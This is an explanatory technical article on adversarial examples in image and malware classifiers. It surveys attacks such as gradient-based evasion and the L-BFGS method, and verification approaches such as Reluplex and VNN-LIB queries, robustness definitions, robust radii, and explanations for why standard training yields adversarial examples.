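# Adversarial Examples and Local Robustness: What Neural Network Verifiers Search For

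## What is an adversarial example, and what does a verifier look for?

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong even though it differs only slightly from one the classifier gets right. A classifier is locally robust at a given image if no adversarial example exists within a fixed distance of that image. An attack is a program that searches for an adversarial example, while a verifier tries either to find one or to prove that none exists within that distance. Attacks came out of computer security and machine learning, and verifiers came out of formal methods, the part of computer science that proves things about programs. For some years the two lines of work had little to do with each other.

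### Classifiers, gradients and distances

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixels and returns one score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image is a list of 28 × 28 = 784 grey values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the logits for "3", "7" and "8" are 4.1, 2.6 and 0.5 and all others are lower, the classifier predicts "3". The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest of the other logits, so a negative margin means the classifier is wrong. If the image in this example does show a 3, the margin is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5.

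A neural network computes its logits layer by layer. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Because each ReLU consists of two straight pieces, the logits of a ReLU network change linearly with the input as long as no unit switches between pieces.

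The gradient of a score with respect to the input is the list of the score's slopes, one per pixel. For the score 3x₁ − 2x₂, the gradient is (3, −2), so raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, but an attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to find which pixels to change, and in which direction, to lower the score fastest.

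Saying that an input has changed "slightly" requires a measure of distance. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance. If two pixels change by 0.3 and −0.4, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.5. The two distances can differ much more when many pixels change. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 but an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. The usual set-up fixes a distance ε and a reference input x₀, typically a test image with a known label. The perturbation set is every input within ε of x₀.

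### The discovery of adversarial examples

The security work began with a concern about spam and malware filters, which were increasingly learned from data. Spammers and malware writers alter their files until the filter lets them through. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data.

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) treats evasion as an optimisation problem. The classifier computes a score g(x) and labels the input x malicious if the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x₀ and looks for the x with the lowest g(x) within a maximum distance of x₀. To find it, the attacker uses gradient descent, taking small steps in the direction that lowers g and moving back to the boundary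 of the permitted region if a step leaves it.

As a demonstration, they attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. They allowed a total change of 5,000 grey levels across the image, about 2.5 per cent of the maximum possible for 784 pixels with 255 levels each. The classifier labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although it looked only faintly like one. The serious test was malware in PDF files. The classifier counted keywords in the file's structure, and the attacker could only add keywords, because deleting objects tends to corrupt a PDF. Adding five to ten keywords was enough for nearly every malicious file to evade a linear classifier.

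Neural networks seemed to hold up much better against the same attack. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions where the gradient is close to zero, so the descent stopped after a few steps or never started. When they added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, the search could continue and evasion increased. Much of the apparent robustness had come from the search getting stuck, and mistaking a stuck search for robustness has been a problem in evaluating attacks ever since.

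The name came from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, who were studying image recognition and had no malware writer in mind. They started from an assumption that most people in computer vision would have granted: an imperceptibly small change to an image does not change what it shows, so a network that generalises well should keep its answer. To test it, they took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that produces that label:

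minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f gives the predicted class, m is the number of pixels, and the last condition keeps every pixel in its legal range. Because solving this exactly is hard, Szegedy and colleagues moved the label condition into the objective and minimised c·|r| plus the network's loss for the label l, which falls as the network's output shifts towards l. They used L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients, and tuned the constant c until the network misclassified the result as l. This method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss is not, so the method finds a close adversarial example without guaranteeing that it is the closest.

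They tested this method on several small MNIST classifiers, on AlexNet, which classifies ImageNet photographs, and on a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images, with a car detector on top. It worked on every sample they tried. They measured the size of each change as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For AlexNet, the average over 64 images was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255, and the network classified all the altered photographs shown in the paper as ostriches. The MNIST classifiers required changes of between 0.058 and 0.14.

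One MNIST network with two hidden layers misclassified every training image after a directed change averaging 0.058, but made no errors under random noise of size 0.1. Adversarial examples are therefore easy to find by following the gradient, but sampling around an image can easily miss them.

The finding that drew the most attention was that an example made for one network often fools another, though how often depends heavily on the pair. In one direction, 87 per cent of the examples carried over between two linear classifiers that differed only in the strength of their regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Only 2 per cent carried over from a two-layer network to a classifier built on an autoencoder. Some of the middling figures overstate how well the examples transferred. The most heavily regularised classifier got 21.1 per cent of one set of adversarial images wrong, but it already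 got 21.2 per cent of the clean ones wrong.

The cleaner experiment used networks trained on separate halves of MNIST. Examples made for a network trained on one half raised the error of a network trained on the other from about 2 per cent to between 5 and 8 per cent. When the perturbations were enlarged to a size of 0.1, the error rose to between 22 and 50 per cent, while random noise of that size left it under 3 per cent. So the weakness is not just an accident of one training run, though most of the smallest perturbations fail to fool a network trained on other data.

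### Proof as a search for a counterexample

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example in every case they tried. When a search finds none, the network may be robust around that input, or the search may have got stuck, as it did on the PDF classifiers. More searching cannot settle which, because the perturbation set contains infinitely many inputs. Even checking only the inputs where each MNIST pixel moves up or down by exactly ε would involve 2⁷⁸⁴ cases, a number with 237 digits.

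One example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers explored replacing its two-gigabyte lookup table with 45 small neural networks of 300 ReLUs each. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out that no number of simulated encounters can show that a continuous function never produces a wrong output between the tested points. Testing can reveal a fault, but proving that there is none requires reasoning about the whole region at once.

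Formal verification starts with a property that has two parts. The precondition defines a region of inputs, and the postcondition is what must hold of the output for every input in that region. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle controller. The precondition covers situations with an obstacle close by, and the postcondition is that the controller must avoid a particular action.

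A verifier usually works on the negation of the property. To check that every input in the region gives an acceptable output, it searches for an input in the region that gives an unacceptable one. The answer sat (short for satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample, or witness. The answer unsat means that no such input exists, which proves the original property. Many verifiers can also answer unknown when their method cannot decide, and any verifier can run out of time, but neither outcome shows whether the property holds.

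A toy network from Katz and colleagues shows the first two answers, sat and unsat. It has one input v, two hidden ReLUs and the output ReLU(v) + ReLU(−v), which equals v for inputs between 0 and 1. If a verifier searches for an input between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1, the answer is sat, with v = 0.5 as a witness. If the output must instead be at least 1.5, the answer is unsat.

A sat answer is easier to trust than an unsat answer because anyone can check it by running the witness through the network once and looking at the output. An unsat answer comes with no such input, so trusting it means trusting the verifier. Ideally, a verifier is sound, meaning it never claims a proof when a counterexample exists, and complete, meaning it always settles the question given enough time.

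### Where the two fields met

People were verifying neural networks before they knew about adversarial examples. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella checked whether a small network's outputs stayed within a safe range for all inputs in a region. They replaced the network's sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, with straight-line approximations. They then gave the problem to an SMT solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a logical formula with arithmetic in it has a solution. When the solver returned a counterexample that did not hold for the real network, they refined the approximation and tried again. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) report in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the network had six neurons, three of them hidden. Katz and colleagues, who also cite a follow-up from 2012, put the limit of the approach at 20 hidden units. The method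 had no pressing use at the time, since nobody had a strong reason to check the neighbourhood of one particular image.

The paper by Szegedy and colleagues gave a reason to verify neural networks and an early hint of how to prove that one is robust. They bounded how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch a change in its input, and noted that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist. But the eight bounds they list multiply to roughly 790,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee.

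Three groups then set out to compute or prove robustness at a single point. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues, 2016) represents the network as a set of constraints, with linear equations for the weighted sums and an either-or condition for each ReLU. It shows that the network assigns a given label to x exactly when the constraints for that label have a solution. If x must also lie within ε of the reference input, the smallest ε that allows a wrong label is the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

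Solving the full system was infeasible, so they searched only the region around each image in which no ReLU switches. This search can find adversarial examples but cannot rule them out, because the nearest one may lie outside the region. On one MNIST network, it found adversarial examples within 20 grey levels for 7.15 per cent of test images, compared with 1.32 per cent for Szegedy's method. Szegedy's method therefore underestimated the share of images with such examples by a factor of more than five, and 7.15 per cent is only a lower limit.

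Huang and colleagues also wanted the guarantee, and wrote that "we reduce verification to a search for adversarial examples." They made the search finite by replacing the continuous region with a grid of points and refining the grid through the layers of the network. Such a grid can miss a change of class. In one of their examples, a network with two inputs gave the same class to a point and its eight neighbours on the grid, although the region contained points of another class. Only the analysis in the first hidden layer exposed the change. Katz and colleagues and Huang and colleagues raised objections to each other's methods that were fair at the time. Katz and colleagues objected that an unsat answer obtained from a grid holds only if the grid represents the region faithfully. Huang and colleagues thought this assumption reasonable for images, whose pixels take discrete values anyway,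 and doubted that a method demonstrated on 300 ReLUs would work on their MNIST network, which had 630,016.

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that handles ReLUs exactly and needs no grid. They used it to test one ACAS Xu network at five reference inputs and five ℓ∞ distances, checking in each case whether any input within that distance changes the network's advice. For the first reference input, Reluplex found an adversarial example within 0.05 (sat) in 24 seconds and proved in 609 seconds that none exists within 0.025 (unsat), so the nearest one lies between those distances. For another input, it proved that none exists within any of the five distances, and the proof for 0.1 took about four hours.

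In these experiments "sat" and "adversarial example" refer to the same thing. Local robustness at x₀ is the property that every x within distance ε of x₀ has a positive margin. Its negation is that some x meets two conditions together:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and margin(x) ≤ 0

An adversarial example within the allowed distance is a satisfying assignment of the negated robustness property, because it is close enough to the original input and the network gives it the wrong label. Biggio's attack stays within the allowed distance and pushes the score towards the wrong label, while Szegedy's requires the wrong label and reduces the distance. A verifier checks whether any input can meet both conditions. If an attack finds one, no sound verifier can prove robustness for that original input and distance, but a failed attack doesn't show that none exists.

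## What exactly does the local robustness property say?

Written out in full, local robustness at a reference input x₀ with label y is a statement about every input in the perturbation set and every wrong class:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε and x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ, and for all classes i ≠ y: f_y(x′) > f_i(x′)

Here f_i(x′) is the logit of class i at x′, and n is the number of pixels. Test accuracy depends on a finite list of labelled images, but the robustness property also covers infinitely many inputs that appear in no data set. For that reason, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts robustness among the properties that a network cannot learn from data alone.

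Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce the statement to the sign of a single number, the smallest margin anywhere in the perturbation set:

min over x′ of min over i ≠ y of [f_y(x′) − f_i(x′)] > 0

Finding this minimum exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every network. A verifier can often avoid the exact calculation, because any guaranteed lower bound above zero proves robustness.

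### The query a verifier receives

The verifier receives the negated property, which is that some x′ in the perturbation set has f_i(x′) ≥ f_y(x′) for at least one wrong class i. This is a disjunction (an "or" statement) with one case per wrong class, so an MNIST query has nine cases. The answer is sat if any case has a solution and unsat if none does.

A toy classifier with two pixels and three classes is enough to show the details. Its logits are

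Y[0] = X[0],  Y[1] = X[1],  Y[2] = 0.3 − 4·X[1]

At the reference input (0.6, 0.05), the logits are 0.6, 0.05 and 0.1, so the network predicts class 0 with a margin of 0.5. Suppose class 0 is correct and each pixel may change by up to ε = 0.2.

Many verifiers read such queries in a text format called VNN-LIB, while a separate file holds the network itself. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the current version a formal grammar. In that style, and without the opening line for the version number, the toy query is:

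```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input  X float64 [2])
  (declare-output Y float64 [3]))

; within 0.2 of (0.6, 0.05), and between 0 and 1
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.4) (<= X[0] 0.8)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 0.25)))

; class 1 or class 2 ties with or beats class 0
(assert (or (>= Y[1] Y[0]) (>= Y[2] Y[0])))
```

The answer is unsat, which is easy to check by hand in this example. Inside the box, Y[0] is at least 0.4, while Y[1] is at most 0.25 and Y[2] is at most 0.3, so neither case of the disjunction can hold. The smallest margin is 0.1, at the corner (0.4, 0).

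*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same convention for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers. Because a specification describes a counterexample, a small mistake in its last line can reverse the verdict. If that line described a win for class 0, the verifier could return the reference input as a witness. If it used "and" instead of "or", a counterexample would need both wrong classes to beat class 0 at once. With ε = 0.3, the verifier would then return unsat, although (0.3, 0.35) lies in the box and belongs to class 1.

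The declared number type, float64, is new in version 2.0. Roy and colleagues point out that networks run in floating-point arithmetic while verifiers often treat them as functions on the real numbers, and that version 1.0 gave users no way to state which they meant.

### The label, ties and the valid range

Papers differ on what y should be. Kaulen and colleagues use the true label. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) use the label the network predicts for x₀. The choice matters only when the network misclassifies x₀. The true-label property is then false at every ε, including ε = 0, because x₀ itself is a counterexample. The predicted-label property may still hold, in which case the network gives the same wrong label to every input within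 ε of x₀. For example, a network that labels every image "3" satisfies the predicted-label property at every x₀ and every ε.

This can affect a published percentage. Le and Cao trained ten networks to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars, stopped training at 84 per cent test accuracy, and counted how many of 100 test images a verifier could prove robust. These networks misclassify about 16 in every 100 test images, and each of those could still count as robust under Le and Cao's definition. The issue hardly arises for MNIST networks with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Verified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and a verifier proves robust, avoids the problem.

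There is a case for using the predicted label in training. *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) observes that a training penalty based on the true label mixes accuracy with robustness, because it penalizes a network for being wrong even where it is perfectly stable. The true-label version also assumes that every input in the perturbation set belongs to class y. Huang and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave the user to choose a region where it holds.

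The property must also specify whether a tie for the highest logit counts as correct. At ε = 0.275 the toy box contains exactly one input where another class draws level, (0.325, 0.325). If the margin must be strictly positive, this input is a counterexample and the answer is sat. If a tie counts as correct, the answer is unsat. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) rules out a tie at the reference input itself by assuming that its highest score is unique. Exact ties are rare in practice, but a rounding error can decide the answer when two logits are nearly tied.

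Clipping the perturbation set to valid pixel values can matter much more. Without clipping, the second pixel of the toy input could fall from 0.05 to −0.15 at ε = 0.2. Class 2 ties with class 0 at (0.5, −0.05), which is 0.1 away from the reference input, so the unclipped query is sat at ε = 0.2, while the clipped one is unsat. A proof over the unclipped set still holds for every valid image in it, but a counterexample may have a negative pixel value. Most of an MNIST image is black background with value 0, so half of each background pixel's unclipped range is invalid.

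### The norm and the scale of ε

The same ε allows different changes in different norms. At ε = 0.3 the toy query is sat in the ℓ∞ norm, with (0.3, 0.35) as a witness. In the ℓ2 norm it is unsat, because the closest valid violation is (0.3, 0), at a distance of 0.304.

Every input within ε in the ℓ2 norm is also within ε in the ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ∞ proof also holds for ℓ2 with the same ε. An ℓ2 proof carries over to ℓ∞ only after dividing ε by √n, where n is the number of pixels. For MNIST, √n is 28. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports 63 per cent verified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 1.58. Although that distance is larger than a pixel's full range of 0 to 1, it guarantees robustness to a simultaneous change in every pixel of only about 0.056, or 14 grey levels.

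Values of ε such as 8/255 reflect how computers store images. Each grey or colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ distance of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows every value to move up or down by as much as 8 levels. Kaulen and colleagues use 2/255 in one experiment, which allows 2 levels. Bastani and colleagues allowed 20 grey levels, or about 0.078.

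Many networks also subtract a mean from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, an ε of 0.031 on the image becomes about 0.125 on the rescaled input. A specification that leaves ε at 0.031 covers only a quarter of the intended range for each pixel. Much smaller errors can also change a result. For the ten MNIST networks of Le and Cao, the average number of images proven robust out of 100 fell from 81.6 to 22.3 as ε rose from 0.006 to 0.008. If their pixels run from 0 to 1, that increase in ε is about half a grey level.

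Stored images contain only whole grey levels, but the property covers all real values between the limits. A proof therefore covers every storable image in the set, while a counterexample may no longer be one after rounding to whole levels. When Bastani and colleagues used the search method of Szegedy and colleagues, they accepted an example only if the wrong class led by at least 0.15, but rounding still invalidated 8.3 per cent of the examples from the MNIST training set.

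### The robust radius and how to locate it

The robust radius is the distance from the reference input to the nearest valid input with a margin of zero or less:

r(x₀) = min { ‖x′ − x₀‖ : x′ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ and margin(x′) ≤ 0 }

The true-label property holds at ε exactly when ε is smaller than r(x₀). A misclassified reference input has radius 0. Alexandr and colleagues call the distance to the decision boundary the "robustness margin", which is easy to confuse with a margin between logits.

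For the toy input, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.275, and the nearest violation is a tie with class 1. However, class 2 has the second-highest logit at the reference input, 0.1 against 0.05 for class 1, and the first violation involving class 2 is at 0.3. To save time, Bastani and colleagues search only for violations involving the class with the second-highest logit at the reference input. On the toy input, this shortcut would overestimate the radius as 0.3.

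Increasing ε only adds inputs to the perturbation set. A counterexample at one distance is still a counterexample at every larger distance, so the property can change from true to false as ε grows but never back. This makes it possible to locate the radius with yes/no queries by bisection:

1. Find a distance a where the answer is unsat and a larger distance b where it is sat. If the network classifies x₀ correctly, a can start at 0.
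2. Run the query at the midpoint, (a + b)/2.
3. If the answer is unsat, replace a with the midpoint. If it is sat, replace b with the distance from x₀ to the counterexample, which is no more than the midpoint.
4. Stop when b − a is small enough. Otherwise go back to step 2.

If the search starts with bounds of 0 and 0.5, the toy query is unsat at 0.25 and then sat at 0.375, 0.3125 and 0.28125. These four queries place the radius between 0.25 and 0.281, even if every counterexample lies at the edge of its box. As long as the verifier answers, each further query at least halves the gap. The Reluplex experiments placed one ACAS Xu radius between 0.025 and 0.05, and five more queries would narrow that gap to less than 0.001. If the verifier times out at some distance, the radius still lies between the largest distance proven robust and the nearest known counterexample, but the gap may stay wide.

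A radius describes only one input, so Bastani and colleagues use two statistics to summarise a whole test set. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs whose radius is at most ε. The adversarial severity is the average radius of those inputs, so a smaller severity is worse. If four images have radii of 5, 15, 30 and 60 grey levels and ε is 20, the frequency is 50 per cent and the severity is 10 grey levels, the average of 5 and 15.

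On a 23-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they found adversarial examples within 20 levels for 61.5 per cent of the images (the frequency), at an average distance of 2.82 levels (the severity). The 7.15 per cent they found on their MNIST network is also a frequency, and the severity there was 12.4 levels. After two rounds of further training on adversarial examples from their own method, that network's frequency improved to 5.03 per cent, but its severity worsened from 12.4 to 11.7 levels. The training probably moved some of the milder cases beyond 20 levels, which removed them from the average and lowered it, so severity is hard to interpret without frequency.

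### Other definitions of robustness

The property that most verifiers check concerns only which class the network ranks first. Casadio and colleagues call this classification robustness and compare it with three other properties also called robustness. They use "standard robustness" for one of those others, which limits how far the network's outputs may move.

| Definition | Condition on every x′ within ε of x₀ | What it guarantees |
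|---|---|---|
| Classification robustness | class y has the highest score | the prediction stays y |
| Strong classification robustness | the probability of y is above η | classification robustness, if η is at least 0.5 |
| Standard robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ | a limit on output change, but not a fixed class |
| Lipschitz robustness | ‖f(x′) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x₀‖ | standard robustness with δ = εL |

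The strong version applies to networks whose outputs are probabilities that sum to 1. If class y has a probability above one half, no other class can match it, so y is the predicted class. A lower threshold doesn't guarantee this. With η = 0.35, for example, y can meet the threshold at 0.40 while another class has 0.45, which makes the prediction wrong. A correct prediction also doesn't guarantee that y reaches a threshold of one half, since y is the predicted class when the probabilities are 0.40 for y and 0.35 and 0.25 for the others.

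Lipschitz robustness limits how steeply the outputs can change. Within a distance ε of x₀, the total change can't exceed εL, which implies standard robustness with δ = εL. The converse doesn't hold, because the outputs could change by as much as δ within a tiny distance of x₀.

Neither standard nor classification robustness implies the other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an ambiguous digit that a network classifies as a 7 with 51 per cent confidence. If a small perturbation lowers this to 49 per cent and another class takes the lead, the predicted class changes even though the output barely does. If the perturbation instead raises it to 91 per cent, the output changes a lot but the class stays the same. In their view, classification robustness wrongly rejects the first change and wrongly allows the second. This objection is reasonable if the confidence figure matters to users,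 but less so if the system acts only on the predicted class.

A Lipschitz limit can guarantee local robustness at a particular input. If no logit can change by more than δ, the correct logit can fall by at most δ while a rival rises by at most δ, so a margin above 2δ at x₀ keeps the prediction fixed. If every logit has a Lipschitz limit of L, the prediction cannot change at any distance below margin/(2L). *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with a known Lipschitz limit, interprets this radius as a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The true distance may be much larger.

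Casadio and colleagues also trained small networks with different robustness penalties and used the verifier Marabou to test which properties held on 200 test images, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, the network trained for standard robustness satisfied that property on 65.8 per cent of images and classification robustness on 2.0 per cent. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied the same two properties on 100 and 34.0 per cent. So a network can satisfy a limit on output change at every test image and still fail classification robustness, the usual property, at about two-thirds of them.

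No network satisfied Lipschitz robustness on any image, which the paper presents as a sign of how hard the property is to guarantee. The choice of constants explains part of this result. With L = 10, the outputs may change by at most 1 at a distance of 0.1, while the standard-robustness test allowed a change of 10. The Lipschitz test was therefore ten times stricter at the edge of the perturbation set, and even stricter closer to the original image.

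They advise avoiding both classification properties where possible, because the properties make no sense for an image that lies on the border between two classes. They concede that most data sets give each image a single label and so usually meet the assumption. If two images with different labels are no more than 2ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε of both. No network can then be locally robust at both images, because it would have to give the midpoint both labels.

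### Why the property is local

Only a network that assigns every input the same class can be locally robust at every input. Suppose a network classifies one image as a 3 and another as a 7, and we move from the first to the second in steps shorter than ε. If the prediction never changed within ε of any input, it would stay the same at each step, and the network would classify the second image as a 3 too. Any network that uses at least two classes therefore has a decision boundary, and inputs close enough to it fail the property. This is why people use verifiers to check local robustness at chosen reference inputs, which they hope are well away from a boundary.

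Leino and colleagues get round this by letting the network abstain. They add an extra answer, ⊥, and define a classifier F as globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other satisfy

F(x₁) = F(x₂), or F(x₁) = ⊥, or F(x₂) = ⊥

The prediction may still change from 3 to 7, but only across a strip at least ε wide in which the network outputs no class.

To build such a network, they start from an ordinary one and compute an upper limit K_i on how fast each logit can change per unit of distance. If the network predicts class j at x, the abstain option gets the logit

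y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of [f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)·ε]

The ⊥ logit is the highest value any other class's logit could reach within ε, plus the most the predicted class j's logit could fall. If ⊥ doesn't have the highest logit, no other class can overtake class j within ε, so the original network is locally robust at x.

The earlier digit has logits of 4.1 for "3" and 2.6 for the runner-up "7". If K is 3 for every class, the abstain logit at ε = 0.2 is 2.6 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.8, which is below 4.1, so the network answers "3". At ε = 0.3 the abstain logit rises to 4.4, so the network abstains.

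Global robustness at ε follows from running this test with ε/2. If two inputs are within ε of each other, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both. When the network gives an answer at both inputs, the original network is locally robust at each for that distance, so it gives all three points the same class. Leino and colleagues note that, in use, this is no different from a system that returns a prediction only after certifying local robustness at ε/2. Their version needs much less computation, because they can compute the limits K_i once, before any input arrives.

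A network that always abstains is also globally robust, so the definition is useful only if the network still labels ordinary images, which requires small limits. Multiplying the stretch of each layer gives a valid limit, but for an ordinarily trained network such as AlexNet, the product is so large that the network would abstain almost everywhere. Leino and colleagues push the limits down during training by penalizing the network whenever it abstains, since ⊥ is never the correct label. A network trained this way achieved the 63 per cent verified accuracy on MNIST.

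They also prove that one global limit can, in principle, certify any finite set of points that separate local limits can certify. This may require a different classifier, but one that gives the same answers on those points. The theorem doesn't show that training will find that classifier.

The guarantee also requires each K_i to be a true upper limit. Leino and colleagues estimate a layer's stretch with the power method, which repeatedly applies the layer's weights to a vector and approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the limit is too small and the network may answer where it should abstain. For this reason, *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) keeps the precomputed limits but calculates them differently.

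## Why do networks trained in the standard way have adversarial examples?

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average loss on a finite list of labelled images, but does not constrain how the network classifies the inputs around them. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly, with high confidence, without being locally robust at any of them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that standard training does not require resistance to adversarial examples, so the training procedure has to include that requirement explicitly. They add that networks have the capacity to meet it, since a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function, including one that stays constant around each training image.

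This explains why training permits adversarial examples, but not why it produces them so reliably. Many functions fit the training images and also stay constant near them, and training could have ended at one of those. Researchers have proposed several reasons why it doesn't, but *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus.

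### Many small changes to a linear score

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are too linear. Take a linear score w·x, with one weight per input value. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η = w₁η₁ + … + wₙηₙ. If no ηᵢ may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ, which makes the term ε|wᵢ|. The worst possible change is therefore ε times the sum of the absolute weights:

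max over ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε of w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, the largest possible change in the weighted sum is 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, which occurs when the signs of the perturbation match those of the weights. If the signs are random, most terms cancel, and the typical change is √3072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017. The directed perturbation has √3072 ≈ 55 times the effect, although both perturbations move every input by the same amount. This is why the MNIST network of Szegedy and colleagues could withstand random noise but fail on every image under a smaller directed perturbation.

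Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the idea on a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. Although this is a quarter of a pixel's range, people can still read the digits because nearly all MNIST pixels are either black or white. They then treated nonlinear networks as if they were linear, taking a single step of size ε in the direction given by the signs of the gradient. Their networks used maxout units, each of which outputs the largest of several linear functions. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 gave an error rate of 87.15 per cent.

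For comparison, they attacked a network of radial basis functions, units that respond only to inputs near a stored point. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 per cent. They also tested whether adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, which would average out over many networks. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks still misclassified 91.1 per cent of the altered digits when the attack targeted the whole ensemble, and 87.9 per cent when it targeted only one member.

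The linear account also predicts that adversarial examples transfer, because networks trained on the same task should learn similar weights. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6 per cent of the time. For the maxout network and the radial basis network, the figure was 54.3 per cent.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind this account by finding where a network switches from one linear piece to another. Images and their adversarial versions lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption, but it rules out only the strict version, in which an image and its adversarial version share one linear piece. A function made of many short pieces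 can still rise steadily. For the single-step attack to work, the signs of the gradient at the image only have to remain a good guide over a distance of ε.

### Boundaries that lie close to the data

The calculation above leaves out the score of the unaltered image, which is also a sum of 3,072 terms. If the image's values matched the weights in sign and averaged 0.3 in size, its score would be 0.3 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 9.2, and a change of 0.96 would not matter. Adding more pixels would increase both numbers in proportion. High dimension and linearity therefore produce adversarial examples only if the classifier also puts weight on directions in which ordinary images hardly vary.

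According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity is not a sufficient explanation for adversarial examples, and that decision boundaries tilt, which brings them close to the data along directions of low variance.

For example, suppose that in a two-dimensional dataset x₁ is at least 1 for one class and at most −1 for the other, while x₂ stays between −0.01 and 0.01 for both. The score x₁ separates the classes, and the point (1, 0) lies at distance 1 from its boundary. The score x₁ + 20x₂ also separates them, because the second term never exceeds 0.2 in magnitude on the data, but its boundary passes within 0.05 of (1, 0). The two classifiers agree on all the data, so they have the same test accuracy. A penalty on large weights would favour the first.

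A related explanation is that networks behave well on the set of natural images and badly just outside it, where they had no training examples. This can't be the whole explanation, because David Stutz and colleagues found in 2019 that adversarial examples also exist within that set.

Tilting describes where the boundary lies, but it does not explain why training would put so much weight on x₂, which carries no information about the class in the example above. According to the next explanation, such directions do carry information in real images.

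### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, meaning that the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker changes every input to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called non-robust. Standard training favors useful features whether or not they are robust.

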